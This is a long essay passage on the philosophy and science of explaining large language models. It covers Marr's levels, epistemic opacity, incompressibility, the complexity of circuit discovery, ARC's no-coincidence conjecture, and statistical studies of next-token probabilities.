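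Even so, "may" here means only that nobody has ruled out the possibility. If a company had lost the source code for its old payroll program and no employee knew how it worked, nobody would take this as a sign that the program was conscious. To consider consciousness likely, we would need a reason to think that the unknown algorithm is of a kind that produces it, and not knowing the algorithm isn't such a reason. The conclusion could still be true even though the inference is bad.

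Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues base their positive case on behaviour, not ignorance. They adapt cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's version of an argument by Alan Turing. If we had always believed that a lifelong pen-pal had a mind, it would be arbitrary to change our view just because the pen-pal turned out to be a machine. They think it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and desires to a chatbot until we have specific reasons not to, but they urge more caution about conscious experience. Blockhead would initially get the same benefit of the doubt, but learning how a system works can still overturn the attribution.

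### What shaped the network and what it does

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a different mistake, confusing what shaped a system with the steps it now takes. Evolution shaped people by favouring those who survived and reproduced, but someone doing a sum carries the one without thinking about reproduction. A monk can even use his evolved brain to choose celibacy. Alexander thinks next-token prediction shaped language models similarly, and the steps inside them can be anything that happened to predict text well. He cites research on how Claude predicts line breaks, which found that the model tracks its place in the line with helix-shaped patterns in its activations.

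Alexander admits that the analogy is "slightly off", because reproduction corresponds better to the profit that AI companies seek when they design models. He thinks next-token prediction is closer to predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and learns from its errors. But this version of the analogy depends on that theory being correct.

Under either version, a language model still differs from a person because it produces a next-token distribution at every step, whereas a person doing a sum does not reproduce at each step. "Next-token predictor" therefore describes what the model does when it runs as well as how it was trained. A brain that works by predictive coding is not quite the same, because its predictions stay inside it, while a model's predictions are its output. Training also scores a model on every token, whereas evolution could act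 only on how whole lives turned out. We might therefore expect a network's internal steps to serve its objective more closely than human thoughts serve reproduction.

This weakens the analogy more than it weakens Alexander's conclusion. Anything the network computes can affect the text only through the logits, but that doesn't explain how the network computes it. A chess engine also produces one move at a time, and "next-move chooser" correctly describes it whether it looks no moves ahead or twenty.

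*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) argues that language models are more than token predictors. Someone who wanted the most basic description of a model could call it a number cruncher. The reason to call it a token predictor instead is presumably that developers optimized it to predict tokens. But developers then optimize it further to answer questions and give advice, so by the same standard it is more than a token predictor. The paper compares this with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started improving it as one. WD-40 remains a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers have not redesigned it for that purpose. This is a good argument about what a model is for, but it doesn't show which algorithm the model uses, since two models with the same purpose could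 use different ones.

Their other argument is that token prediction alone cannot explain why models are good at different things. One model answers questions about baseball well but is bad at telling you how to whisk an egg, while another gives good baking advice, and both predict tokens. This is correct, but the obvious explanation is that the two models had different training. That is a statistical explanation, so the example does not show that we need an algorithmic one. Two models with the same training text would make a better case if one handled unfamiliar questions much better than the other.

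### Which level an explanation should occupy

People who agree that the mechanics leave something unexplained disagree about what kind of explanation is needed. Kelly wants a theory of the model as a whole. He compares "pattern matching" to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but does not explain why the river forms the drainage system it does. He argues that accounts based on the training objective omit the network's internal organization. Interpretability researchers describe circuits, but he argues that even a complete list of a model's parts would not be a theory of the whole. He also argues that accounts comparing models to minds start from behaviour and lack a mechanism.

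Kelly takes as his precedent the physicist Sadi Carnot, who worked out what a theory of heat engines would have to explain before statistical mechanics existed. Kelly proposes classifying language models as large-scale systems of "representational compression". So far this is more a label than an explanation. It would not help anyone predict, for example, whether replacing a pattern for France with one for Spain would change "Paris" to "Madrid".

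Beckmann and Queloz give a reason to doubt that a single theory will cover a whole model. They define understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three kinds:

- In conceptual understanding, one feature responds to many descriptions of the same thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages.
- In state-of-the-world understanding, the model connects features into facts, for example by linking Michael Jordan to basketball.
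- In principled understanding, a compact circuit replaces many memorized facts with a rule that generates them.

On their account, all three can exist in the same model alongside verbatim memory and simple word statistics, so we should ask which mechanism handles a particular task. A model might apply a rule when it adds two numbers and recite from memory when it quotes a poem. Some philosophers will object to calling any of this understanding. Kelly notes that a model that represents spatial relations does not automatically understand space. That dispute is partly about the word "understanding", and settling it would not tell us which mechanism a model uses.

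*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the best way to divide a network into parts depends on the purpose, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception. It rejects the search for one correct division. Biologists likewise study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the only real level. The paper also rejects a sharp contrast between studying behaviour and studying mechanisms. A model's behaviour in unusual cases and the patterns in its failures can be evidence about its algorithm, just as puzzles can reveal how far ahead a chess engine searches.

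*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* sounds less flexible, because it argues that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well a proposed explanation fits has a definite answer. It also requires explanations to be causal and falsifiable. I do not think these positions conflict as much as they seem to, because several levels of explanation can be legitimate while claims at each level are still right or wrong. For example, an engine either searches three moves ahead or it does not, even if another researcher prefers to study its processor.

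### How to test a proposed algorithm

Whatever level they choose, researchers need to show that the network uses what they describe. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with it. Similarly, researchers may find information in a network's activations that has no effect on its output. Only an intervention, such as replacing the activation pattern for France with the one for Spain, can show whether the network uses that information.

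Two explanations can both pass such tests and still answer different questions. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* applies its four axes to in-context learning and grokking, where this happens easily. In-context learning is when a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Grokking is when a network that seemed only to memorize its training examples suddenly starts to get new ones right. One researcher might explain grokking by describing the algorithm the network ends up with, and another by describing why the change came so late in training. These explanations differ in temporal scope, and both could be right. The paper also uses the taxonomy to set out what a more mature science of language models would require.

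### What networks could compute and what training finds

The theorems about universality and Turing completeness show only what networks could compute, not what they learn in training. Zakai concedes this by writing "in principle". Also, within a single pass, a transformer can carry out a general algorithm only in an unrolled form, for problems up to a certain size. Writing out intermediate steps lets it handle larger problems, but the length of text it can process still limits their size.

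The theorems therefore show only that if a computer can carry out a given procedure, some network could too. This refutes the general claim that no network could, but it is not evidence that any particular model does. Arguing that a model must reason because networks are Turing complete is a mistake much like the Redescription Fallacy, since both draw conclusions about a particular trained network from facts about networks in general.

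The case for a missing explanation applies even if training found nothing sophisticated. In Marr's sense, looking up stored answers is an algorithm, and so is applying thousands of rules of thumb. The person betting on the chess game would find it useful to know that the engine only recalls stored positions. If language models use only shortcuts, that is a fact about the algorithmic level, and researchers would still have to discover which shortcuts the models use and where these fail.

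Simple arithmetic shows that a model cannot store all its training text word for word. According to Millière and Buckner, the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. That is about 29 tokens per weight, while a weight in the usual 16-bit format can hold roughly one token's ID number. The network must have compressed or discarded most of the text, although models can still reproduce some passages exactly. The calculation does not show whether the compression relies on general rules or on many shallow regularities.

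If a language model relies mostly on shallow regularities, there might be no description of its algorithm much shorter than the weights. The chess engine example doesn't address this possibility, because the engine's search depth is a single number that somebody chose.

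## The case that a complete explanation may be out of reach

If a network had no description much shorter than its weights, anyone with the weights could still recompute its outputs exactly, but perhaps nobody could understand why it produced them. Philosophers of science discussed this kind of situation before large language models existed, because scientists had come to rely on computer simulations that no one could follow step by step.

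### Processes that nobody can follow

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every epistemically relevant part of it. The process is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know them all. The payroll program with the lost source code is opaque to the company's employees, but probably not essentially opaque, since a patient programmer might work it out.

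Humphreys thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce. Language models seem to be opaque for the same reason. A person doing one calculation per second, nonstop, would need more than 4,000 years to do the 140 billion multiplications and additions required to produce one token from a model with 70 billion weights. A million people sharing the work could finish in under two days, but none of them would have followed the whole calculation.

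The strength of this case depends largely on what counts as "epistemically relevant". Humphreys notes that one person may consider a step in a proof an important part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to include. Every multiplication is relevant to checking that a program computed a token correctly, but most are probably not relevant to learning the model's algorithm, just as most of the cogs in Marr's cash register are not relevant to learning how it adds.

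Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a mountain of tape in which turbulence and temperature would be hard to recognize. The full record explains little, but turbulence and temperature are much simpler than the record. So we might still be able to grasp an algorithmic explanation even if we cannot follow a recomputation.

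Opacity can also decrease. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that it comes in degrees, and that a process can be more opaque to one person than to another, or less opaque to someone who has learned more about it. Only essential opacity has a minimum level that learning cannot reduce. Humphreys himself says the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now require a simulation.

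In *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, Buijsman and Durán (2024) apply Humphreys's weaker definition of opacity to machine-learning models and find them highly opaque. They describe a debate about whether this matters, in which some philosophers hold that people are justified in believing a program's outputs if it is reliable enough, even if nobody can follow how it works. Reliability may be a good reason to trust a model, but it does not explain what the model does.

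Bowman (2023) comes closer to claiming essential opacity in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*. He writes that any attempt at a precise explanation of a language model's behaviour is "doomed to be too complex for any human to understand", because the model has hundreds of billions of connections. But the number of parts doesn't establish this by itself, since a glass of water has far more parts and its behaviour can still be described briefly. Bowman needs a reason to think that networks have no such short description.

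### Short code and long weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give a reason to think a complete explanation may be out of reach. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects in photographs. After training, the network has millions of weights. Researchers understand the code, teach it to students, and can inspect every weight in the trained network, but Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels that they grasp how it tells a cat from a dog.

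Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the problem with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, though people have long tried to distill the game into instruction books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the rules of good play have a heavy tail, meaning that however many a player has learned, the remaining ones would still improve their play a good deal.

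The difference depends on whether the good moves follow a simple pattern, not on the enormous number of possible Go games. In Nim, where players take turns removing objects from piles, a short rule in binary arithmetic gives perfect play no matter how large the piles are.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that knowledge of the everyday world follows from a general principle. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, often held by children and clowns, and red in a famous song. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them, along with similar facts about thousands of other kinds of object. This is also why they distrust the comparison with a gas. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The weights of a trained network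 seem more like the cells than the atoms in this respect.

Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, at least for now, researchers should try to understand the learning rules, the architecture and the objective. People can write these down compactly and change them to build new systems. Guest and colleagues give a similar list of what we already know, but Lillicrap and Kording do not think that knowing these things tells us how the trained network works. They recommend this approach because they consider understanding the trained network directly much harder.

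They also allow that someone may find a compact way to describe trained networks. A useful description would let programmers write a strong Go program or image recognizer directly, without training it, which is very close to Marr's test. But such a description may be impossible, and they suggest looking for ways to prove that it is.

Ierusalem and Senin (2019), in *What does it mean to understand?*, reply that understanding a network's code is not the same as understanding the network. They imagine a model with 10,000 lines of code and only 1,000 weights, and claim that we would still understand the code better. If so, something besides length makes weights hard to understand. They also object that knowing the training recipe does not let anyone predict that 101 layers will work better than 100. This objection limits Lillicrap and Kording's advice, because someone who understood the recipe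 well should be able to predict more of its results.

### Incompressibility

Lillicrap and Kording suspect that trained networks have a property similar to what mathematicians call incompressibility. A sequence is incompressible if no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is probably about as long as the list itself. This is because there are far fewer short programs than long sequences. Fewer than one in a thousand sequences of coin tosses can be shortened by more than ten digits, however long they are.

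Taken literally, however, this definition leaves out what makes Go hard. A short program could play perfect Go by searching every possible continuation to the end, but it would never finish choosing its first move. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so its training code, the rules of chess and the random seeds are, in principle, a short program that prints all its weights. That program would not explain why the network prefers one move to another. Lillicrap and Kording are looking for a short description that people can use without an endless search or repeating the training.

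A language model's weights may have no short description, because a program that printed them would have to include the trillions of tokens of text used in training. Even if the weights can't be compressed, the model could still have a short explanation, because some of the information in them has no effect on behaviour. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output. Incompressibility would put an explanation out of reach only if the behaviour itself had no short description, even one that allowed occasional errors.

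*Do we understand how neural networks work?* by Gyges describes an extreme case in which training produces a system with nothing wasted, so the only correct explanation of anything it does is the entire system. Gyges predicts that networks will become harder to explain as they get more advanced, and in some cases impossible.

Trained networks have not generally reached this extreme, since engineers can often train a smaller network to imitate a larger one. But Lillicrap and Kording reported that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not readily be shrunk below about 100,000 parameters. They add that people cannot understand the smaller networks either. Being able to shrink a network shows that some of its original weights were redundant, but it does not show that a person could understand what remains.

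Proving that a network has no short description is also hard. No general procedure can find the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence, so researchers who fail to find a short description of a network may have missed one that exists.

### Computational irreducibility

A short description of a system may be of little use if following it takes as long as running the system. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, calls a process computationally irreducible if no method gives its result much faster than going through its steps.

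His best-known example, Rule 30, starts with a row of white cells with one black cell in the middle, and adds new rows below it. The colour of each new cell depends on two questions about the row above: is the cell to the upper left black, and is at least one of the cells directly above and to the upper right black? The new cell is black if exactly one answer is yes. In the first five rows, the middle cell is black, black, white, black and black, and no obvious pattern appears further down.

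Now suppose a new cell is black if exactly one of its two neighbours in the row above was black. This rule produces a symmetrical picture, so the neighbours of the middle cell always match, and the middle cell is white in every row after the first. We know its colour in the billionth row without working out the rows in between. Wolfram suspects that Rule 30 has no such shortcut, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling the question.

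In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram connects the core phenomena of machine learning and biological evolution to computational irreducibility. His company's description of the book version presents learning more as a way of sampling the complexity that simple programs naturally produce than as a matter of hidden design. If that is right, a network may succeed because training found a computation that happens to work, and there may be no neat account of why it works.

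Irreducibility applies to a trained model only if we can't answer our question about it faster than by running it. This is plausible if we want to know the exact wording of a long essay, since each token becomes part of the next input. But some other questions can be answered faster. If a model adds reliably, for example, we can predict its answer to a sum with a pocket calculator, using far less computation. Even Rule 30 is partly predictable, because the outermost cells of its pattern are black in every row. We could therefore have good explanations of many things a model does even if its exact output were irreducible.

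Incompressibility and irreducibility are also independent of each other. Rule 30 has a very short description but may take a long time to run. The reverse is true of a telephone directory, which has no short description but lets anyone look up a number in seconds.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if a network contains a small circuit for some behaviour, researchers still have to find it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the difficulty of this search grows with the size of the network. They worked with multi-layer perceptrons, whose layers are like the feed-forward layers in a transformer.

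One problem in explaining a network is to find, for a given input and limit u, a set of at most u units that produces the same output as the whole network when the other units are removed, or to establish that no such set exists. Trying every set becomes impossible as networks grow. A network of 30 units has about a billion possible sets, and one of 300 units has about 10⁹⁰.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. We can check a proposed circuit quickly by removing everything else and running the network on the input. But a fast method that always found a circuit would also solve thousands of other hard problems, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The problem is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. That version is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, and even checking a proposed circuit may be infeasible.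 The problem remains hard when the network is shallow, and when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size.

Some related problems are easy. One is to find units that respond strongly to every input in one set and weakly to every input in another, which is essentially a search for Marr's grandmother cell. Another is to find a circuit that reproduces the output for one input, plus one unit that the circuit needs. A program can remove units one at a time until the output changes. The units left just before the change make up the circuit, and the last unit removed is the one it needs. But the circuit may also include many units that contribute nothing. Adolfi and colleagues think a popular automated method, which removes components one at a time if the effect is small, gives interesting results because it solves a problem of this easier kind.

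These worst-case results imply that no fast method works for every network, if the usual assumptions hold, but they do not establish whether trained networks are among the hard ones. The NP-complete problem can be translated into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that is also NP-complete, and existing programs solve many practical cases of satisfiability reasonably well.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it. They cite methods that disagree with one another or find circuits that fail on new inputs. These failures are some evidence against such a structure, but they could also be due to poor methods. The paper's results also concern sets of individual units, and a behaviour that involves thousands of units might have a short description in terms of features.

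People can also deliberately build networks that are hard to explain. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) note in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that, in the worst case, cryptographic methods can hide properties of a network from anyone with realistic computing power, even if they have all its weights.

### What generalization shows

The most common reply to these arguments is that a network that handles new cases well must have found some structure. Gyges makes this point about addition, although he is pessimistic about explaining networks in general. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, or more than a billion pairs for each weight in a model with 70 billion weights. A model that reliably adds such numbers cannot have memorized all the answers, so it must use some shorter method.

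This is a good argument against pure memorization, but it does not show that the method is short enough for a person to grasp. A Go network also plays well in positions it never encountered in training, and there are far more of these than it has weights. Its weights are already a very short description compared with a table of the best move in every position. Lillicrap and Kording ask whether there is a description much shorter than the weights, and we cannot answer that from the network's success in new positions.

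A better reply is that a single behaviour may have a short explanation even if the whole network does not. No summary of an encyclopedia contains all its facts, but we can easily explain how a reader finds the entry on balloons. Gyges says that researchers can explain a few of the things language models do as precisely as they could explain a can opener, and that they have explained some very small networks in full. The balloon example does not show that nobody can explain how a model adds.

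Accepting this reply means giving up on a complete explanation, and the reply works less well for the safety questions that people most want answered. For example, the claim that a model will never help with a certain crime covers every possible input. A collection of explained behaviours would not establish it unless we knew that nothing was missing.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, hopes that claims of this kind also have explanations. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always happen for a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the decimal expansion of π instead of 10%, we would expect an explanation, even if nobody could prove it.

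ARC turned this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which are made of simple logic gates and are unrelated to the circuits that interpretability researchers look for. A reversible circuit C maps each string of 3n bits to a string of 3n bits, and every gate can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

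This property would be an outrageous coincidence in a circuit that scrambled its input at random. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a chance of 1 in 1,024 of producing an output that does too. We would expect about a thousand such outputs. The chance of getting none is approximately

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

which is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. But a circuit can easily have the property for a reason. If it simply flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros always gives an output that ends in ones.

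The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checking program V that takes as input a circuit C and a proposed explanation π, which is a string of bits. Polynomial time means that V's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

- For every circuit C that has property P, there is an explanation π of polynomial length that V accepts.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no explanation at all.

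If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. The weaker requirement lets V accept explanations that only make the property plausible. For example, suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. It then has about a 1 in 3 chance of having property P, so having P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence. V must accept every circuit of this type that has P. It can do this by accepting all circuits of this type, because they are very rare among random circuits.

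ARC cares about the conjecture because a trained network also has a very surprising property. It predicts its training data far better than a random network would. ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense. Dunbar and Aaronson think a refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect some inside AI models. They think a proof would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure.

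Even if it is true, the conjecture does not contradict anything that Lillicrap and Kording or Adolfi and colleagues claim. ARC does not require that people be able to understand π. It suspects that π need not be much longer than the circuit, but for a language model, π could still be about as long as the weights. The conjecture is also only that an explanation exists, not that anyone can find it in a reasonable time.

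Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. ARC expects that even if it is true, probably nobody can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, because those axioms cannot rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. A follow-up post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (March 2025), argues that a slightly weakened version implies arbitrarily stronger ones, given a further assumption that its author finds plausible.

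Dunbar and Aaronson have taken a first step from logic circuits towards neural networks. The conjecture concerns systems whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, since otherwise the coincidence would not be surprising. They showed that very wide networks with random weights behave this way only if the nonlinear function in each unit averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. The common function that sets negative numbers to zero does not, so different inputs give more and more similar outputs as the network gets deeper. Subtracting a constant from the function fixes this. Their result applies to untrained networks, though, and whether the conjecture holds for networks of any kind is still open.

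ARC has since turned to a more practical target. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes its "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that a method using a system's internal structure should be able to estimate any quantity at least as well as we can by running the system on random inputs. Such a method could be useful without explaining the network completely, because it would only have to predict the network's behaviour as accurately as testing does.

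## How much of a model's behaviour token probabilities explain

ARC's method is still a conjecture, but we can already predict some of a language model's mistakes by checking how common the relevant text is, without examining its network. This statistical explanation is most convincing when it predicts something nobody would otherwise expect.

### Probable and improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) borrowed their approach from biology and cognitive science. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and depend on stored seeds much more than scrub jays do. A biologist would guess from this, without studying either bird's brain, that nutcrackers have better spatial memory, and experiments confirm it. Since language models learn by predicting text from the internet, McCoy and colleagues guessed that a model would do better when the correct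 answer was probable text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference.

In one of the paper's tasks, GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" became "Fgnl urer!" The procedure is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences from a news site and only 13% of the shuffled ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The shuffled sentences were made by replacing some words in the news sentences with improbable ones and then shuffling the new words. Tokenization, which may explain the trouble with "strawberry", is not an obvious explanation here, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words correctly.

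How common a task is also affects how well a model does it. Internet users often hide spoilers by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and they use a shift of 12 less than a hundredth as often. When GPT-4 had to undo a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

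Bayes' rule shows why the probability of an answer might matter in a task that has only one correct answer:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate message fits the cipher text, and the second measures how probable the message is as ordinary writing. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong message, so the second has no effect. As a made-up example, suppose an imperfect decoder gives the correct message a fit of 0.6 and a similar wrong message a fit of 0.1. If both messages are equally common as text, the correct one gets 0.6 / 0.7, or 86% of the probability. If the wrong one is a hundred times as common, the correct one gets 0.6 / 10.6, or about 6%. McCoy and colleagues offer this as an analysis at Marr's computational level and do not claim that the network carries out the calculation.

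The same reasoning implies that the input's probability should matter less, since the model does not generate the input. When GPT-4 encoded sentences, its accuracy fell from 21% for probable inputs to 11% for improbable ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant effect.

These models are now outdated. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, found that this training only partly removed the effect of probability on accuracy. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It handled rare tasks about as well as common ones until the tests became harder. For example, it sorted words into reverse alphabetical order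 about as well as into alphabetical order, but did worse at reverse order when all the words began with "i".

The length of o1's hidden reasoning gave further evidence. Forming acronyms from the second letters of words is a rare task, and o1 scored 99.9% on it, compared with 100% for first letters, but it used far more tokens. A current model might decode every sentence in the original test, so accuracy would no longer show an effect of probability, but the amount of reasoning the model needed could still depend on it.

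The prediction succeeded, and nobody had to examine the network's internals to make it. But it concerns only the gap between 51% and 13% accuracy, and the 13% also needs explaining. A shuffled sentence with odd words has almost certainly never appeared in any text, and nobody could guess one by luck. Some part of GPT-4 must have been shifting letters, though not very reliably, and text frequency does not explain how.

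### Counting short word sequences

The most literal statistical explanation of a token is a count. An n-gram model looks only at the last n − 1 words and calculates

P(next word) = (times those words and then the next word occur in the corpus) / (times those words occur in the corpus).

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a text that begins "London is the biggest city in". A 3-gram model predicts the next word from only the last two, "city in", so it may well continue with "India". Longer sequences would fix this, but most long sequences never occur even in a huge corpus, so in practice n can be at most 4 or 5. An infini-gram model partly avoids this limit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that it finds the longest sequence at the end of the text that also occurs in the training data, then counts what follows it there.

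Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how often rules like these pick the same next token as a transformer with 160 million weights, trained on short children's stories. A rule may keep a recent token, ignore it, or treat it as a wildcard that any token can fill. For example, after "Roxy loved to", a rule that matched a full stop, any token, and then "loved to" predicted "play". The transformer also predicted "play", although the story continued with "climb". For each token in new stories, Nguyen then looked for the rule whose probabilities came closest to the model's.

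| Rules available, using up to seven tokens of context | Same top choice as the model |
|---|---|
| One fixed rule: the longest match in the training data | 57% |
| The best rule that uses an unbroken run of recent tokens | 66% |
| The best rule that may also ignore tokens | 71% |
| The best rule that may also use wildcards | 78% |

A slightly different measure of closeness raised the last figure to 79%. On Wikipedia, with a larger model, the figure was 68%.

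These percentages are impressive, but only the first row is a real prediction. In the other rows, Nguyen chose the rule after seeing what the model did, from as many as 378 rules in the last row. With that many rules to choose from, one could match the model's behaviour by chance. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions, and says that an explanation would have to specify in advance which rule applies and why.

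A newer study avoids the problem by fixing the formula for a given model. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 training snapshots of models with up to 12 billion weights. For each snapshot, they predicted the logarithm of the probability the model gave to a word from three quantities: how common the word is, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words. The test sentences did not occur in the training data. Early in training, the three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The fit then got worse, especially for the largest models, but after the first few steps the quantities always explained at least half of the variance.

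If a formula explains 50% of the variance, its typical error is still 71% (√0.5) of the error we would make by guessing the average every time. If it explains 98%, the figure is only 14%. The largest models began to do better on standard benchmarks at the stage of training when the formula's fit was declining. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that these models' predictions come to reflect more complex cues.

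Other recent evidence shows the match weakening as models get larger. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared the Pythia family of models with 5-gram scores from Wikipedia. The rank correlation was 0.57 for a model with 70 million weights and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion.

Even a strong correlation would not show that a network counts word sequences, because any two good predictors of English will often agree. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) reports that, for contexts of up to 32 tokens, its language-model baselines all reach about the same loss, probably because that loss is close to the lowest possible for the text. Separate evidence that some networks contain parts dedicated to particular n-grams came from examining the networks themselves.

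Tests of this kind are also hard to run on the most capable models. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, point out that companies such as OpenAI and Google publish neither the weights nor the training data of their commercial models. Without the data, outsiders cannot count how often word sequences appear in it. The strongest n-gram results therefore come from models much smaller than those most people use, tested before any training as chat assistants.

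### One token that changes the answer

The studies so far compare a model's probabilities with text that already exists. We can also use the probabilities to ask which steps in a long answer mattered. A common measure of how open a step is comes from information theory. The entropy of a next-token distribution, in bits, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Suppose a model solving a problem has just written "3 + 4 =". It might give one token a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.97 × 0.044 + 3 × 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.24 bits. At the start of the next sentence, four tokens such as "So" and "However" might have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.53 + 0.52 + 0.46 + 0.33, or about 1.85 bits. The effective number of options, which Yang and colleagues measured, is 1.2 in the first case and 3.6 in the second.

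High entropy does not mean that the choice is important. A model may be undecided between "big" and "large", and either word may lead to the same answer. To find out which choices matter, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, made the choices differently and let the model continue. They started with one complete answer. At each position, they tried every reasonably probable alternative token, generated many continuations, and recorded the final answers. The chance of a given final answer at that position is then

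P(answer) = Σ P(token) × P(answer | token),

where the sum covers the possible tokens. One of their illustrations is the question of who is the British head of state. Suppose that the model has written "The current year is" and gives "2021" a probability of 0.3 and "2024" a probability of 0.7. If 95% of continuations from "2021" end with Queen Elizabeth, and 5% of those from "2024" do, her overall chance is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.32. (These numbers are invented too.) As soon as the program draws the year, the chance jumps to 0.95 or falls to 0.05. Bigelow and colleagues call such a token a forking token.

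"Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation" found many tokens in GPT-3.5's answers where sampling a different token would probably have led to a very different outcome, including some punctuation marks and spaces. For one factual question, the most likely final answer was the correct one, the actress Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, when almost all the probability suddenly shifted to Mia Sara, a wrong answer. An ordinary measure of confidence would miss this shift, because the name is almost certain by the end of the answer.

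The 2024 results made the process look rather chaotic. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent noise to drawing too few samples. If an answer's true chance is 0.5 and we estimate it from 20 continuations, the standard error is √(0.25/20), or 0.11, so differences of ten percentage points between neighbouring tokens can easily be sampling error. With 1,000 continuations, the standard error is 0.016. In tests on two models with 8 billion weights each, the estimated chances varied smoothly from token to token as the number of samples grew, apart from sharp changes at a few forking points. The tests used multiple-choice questions with fairly short reasoning, and the pattern may not hold for larger models or longer tasks.

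Resampling provides good causal evidence about the text. If replacing only one token changes the final answer, that token made a difference. Bigelow and colleagues also suggested in 2024 that unexpected forks might mean that a model does not plan its answer and in effect chooses it during generation. This is harder to establish, because the answers would fork in the same place if the network had prepared two possible endings and a comma determined which one it produced.

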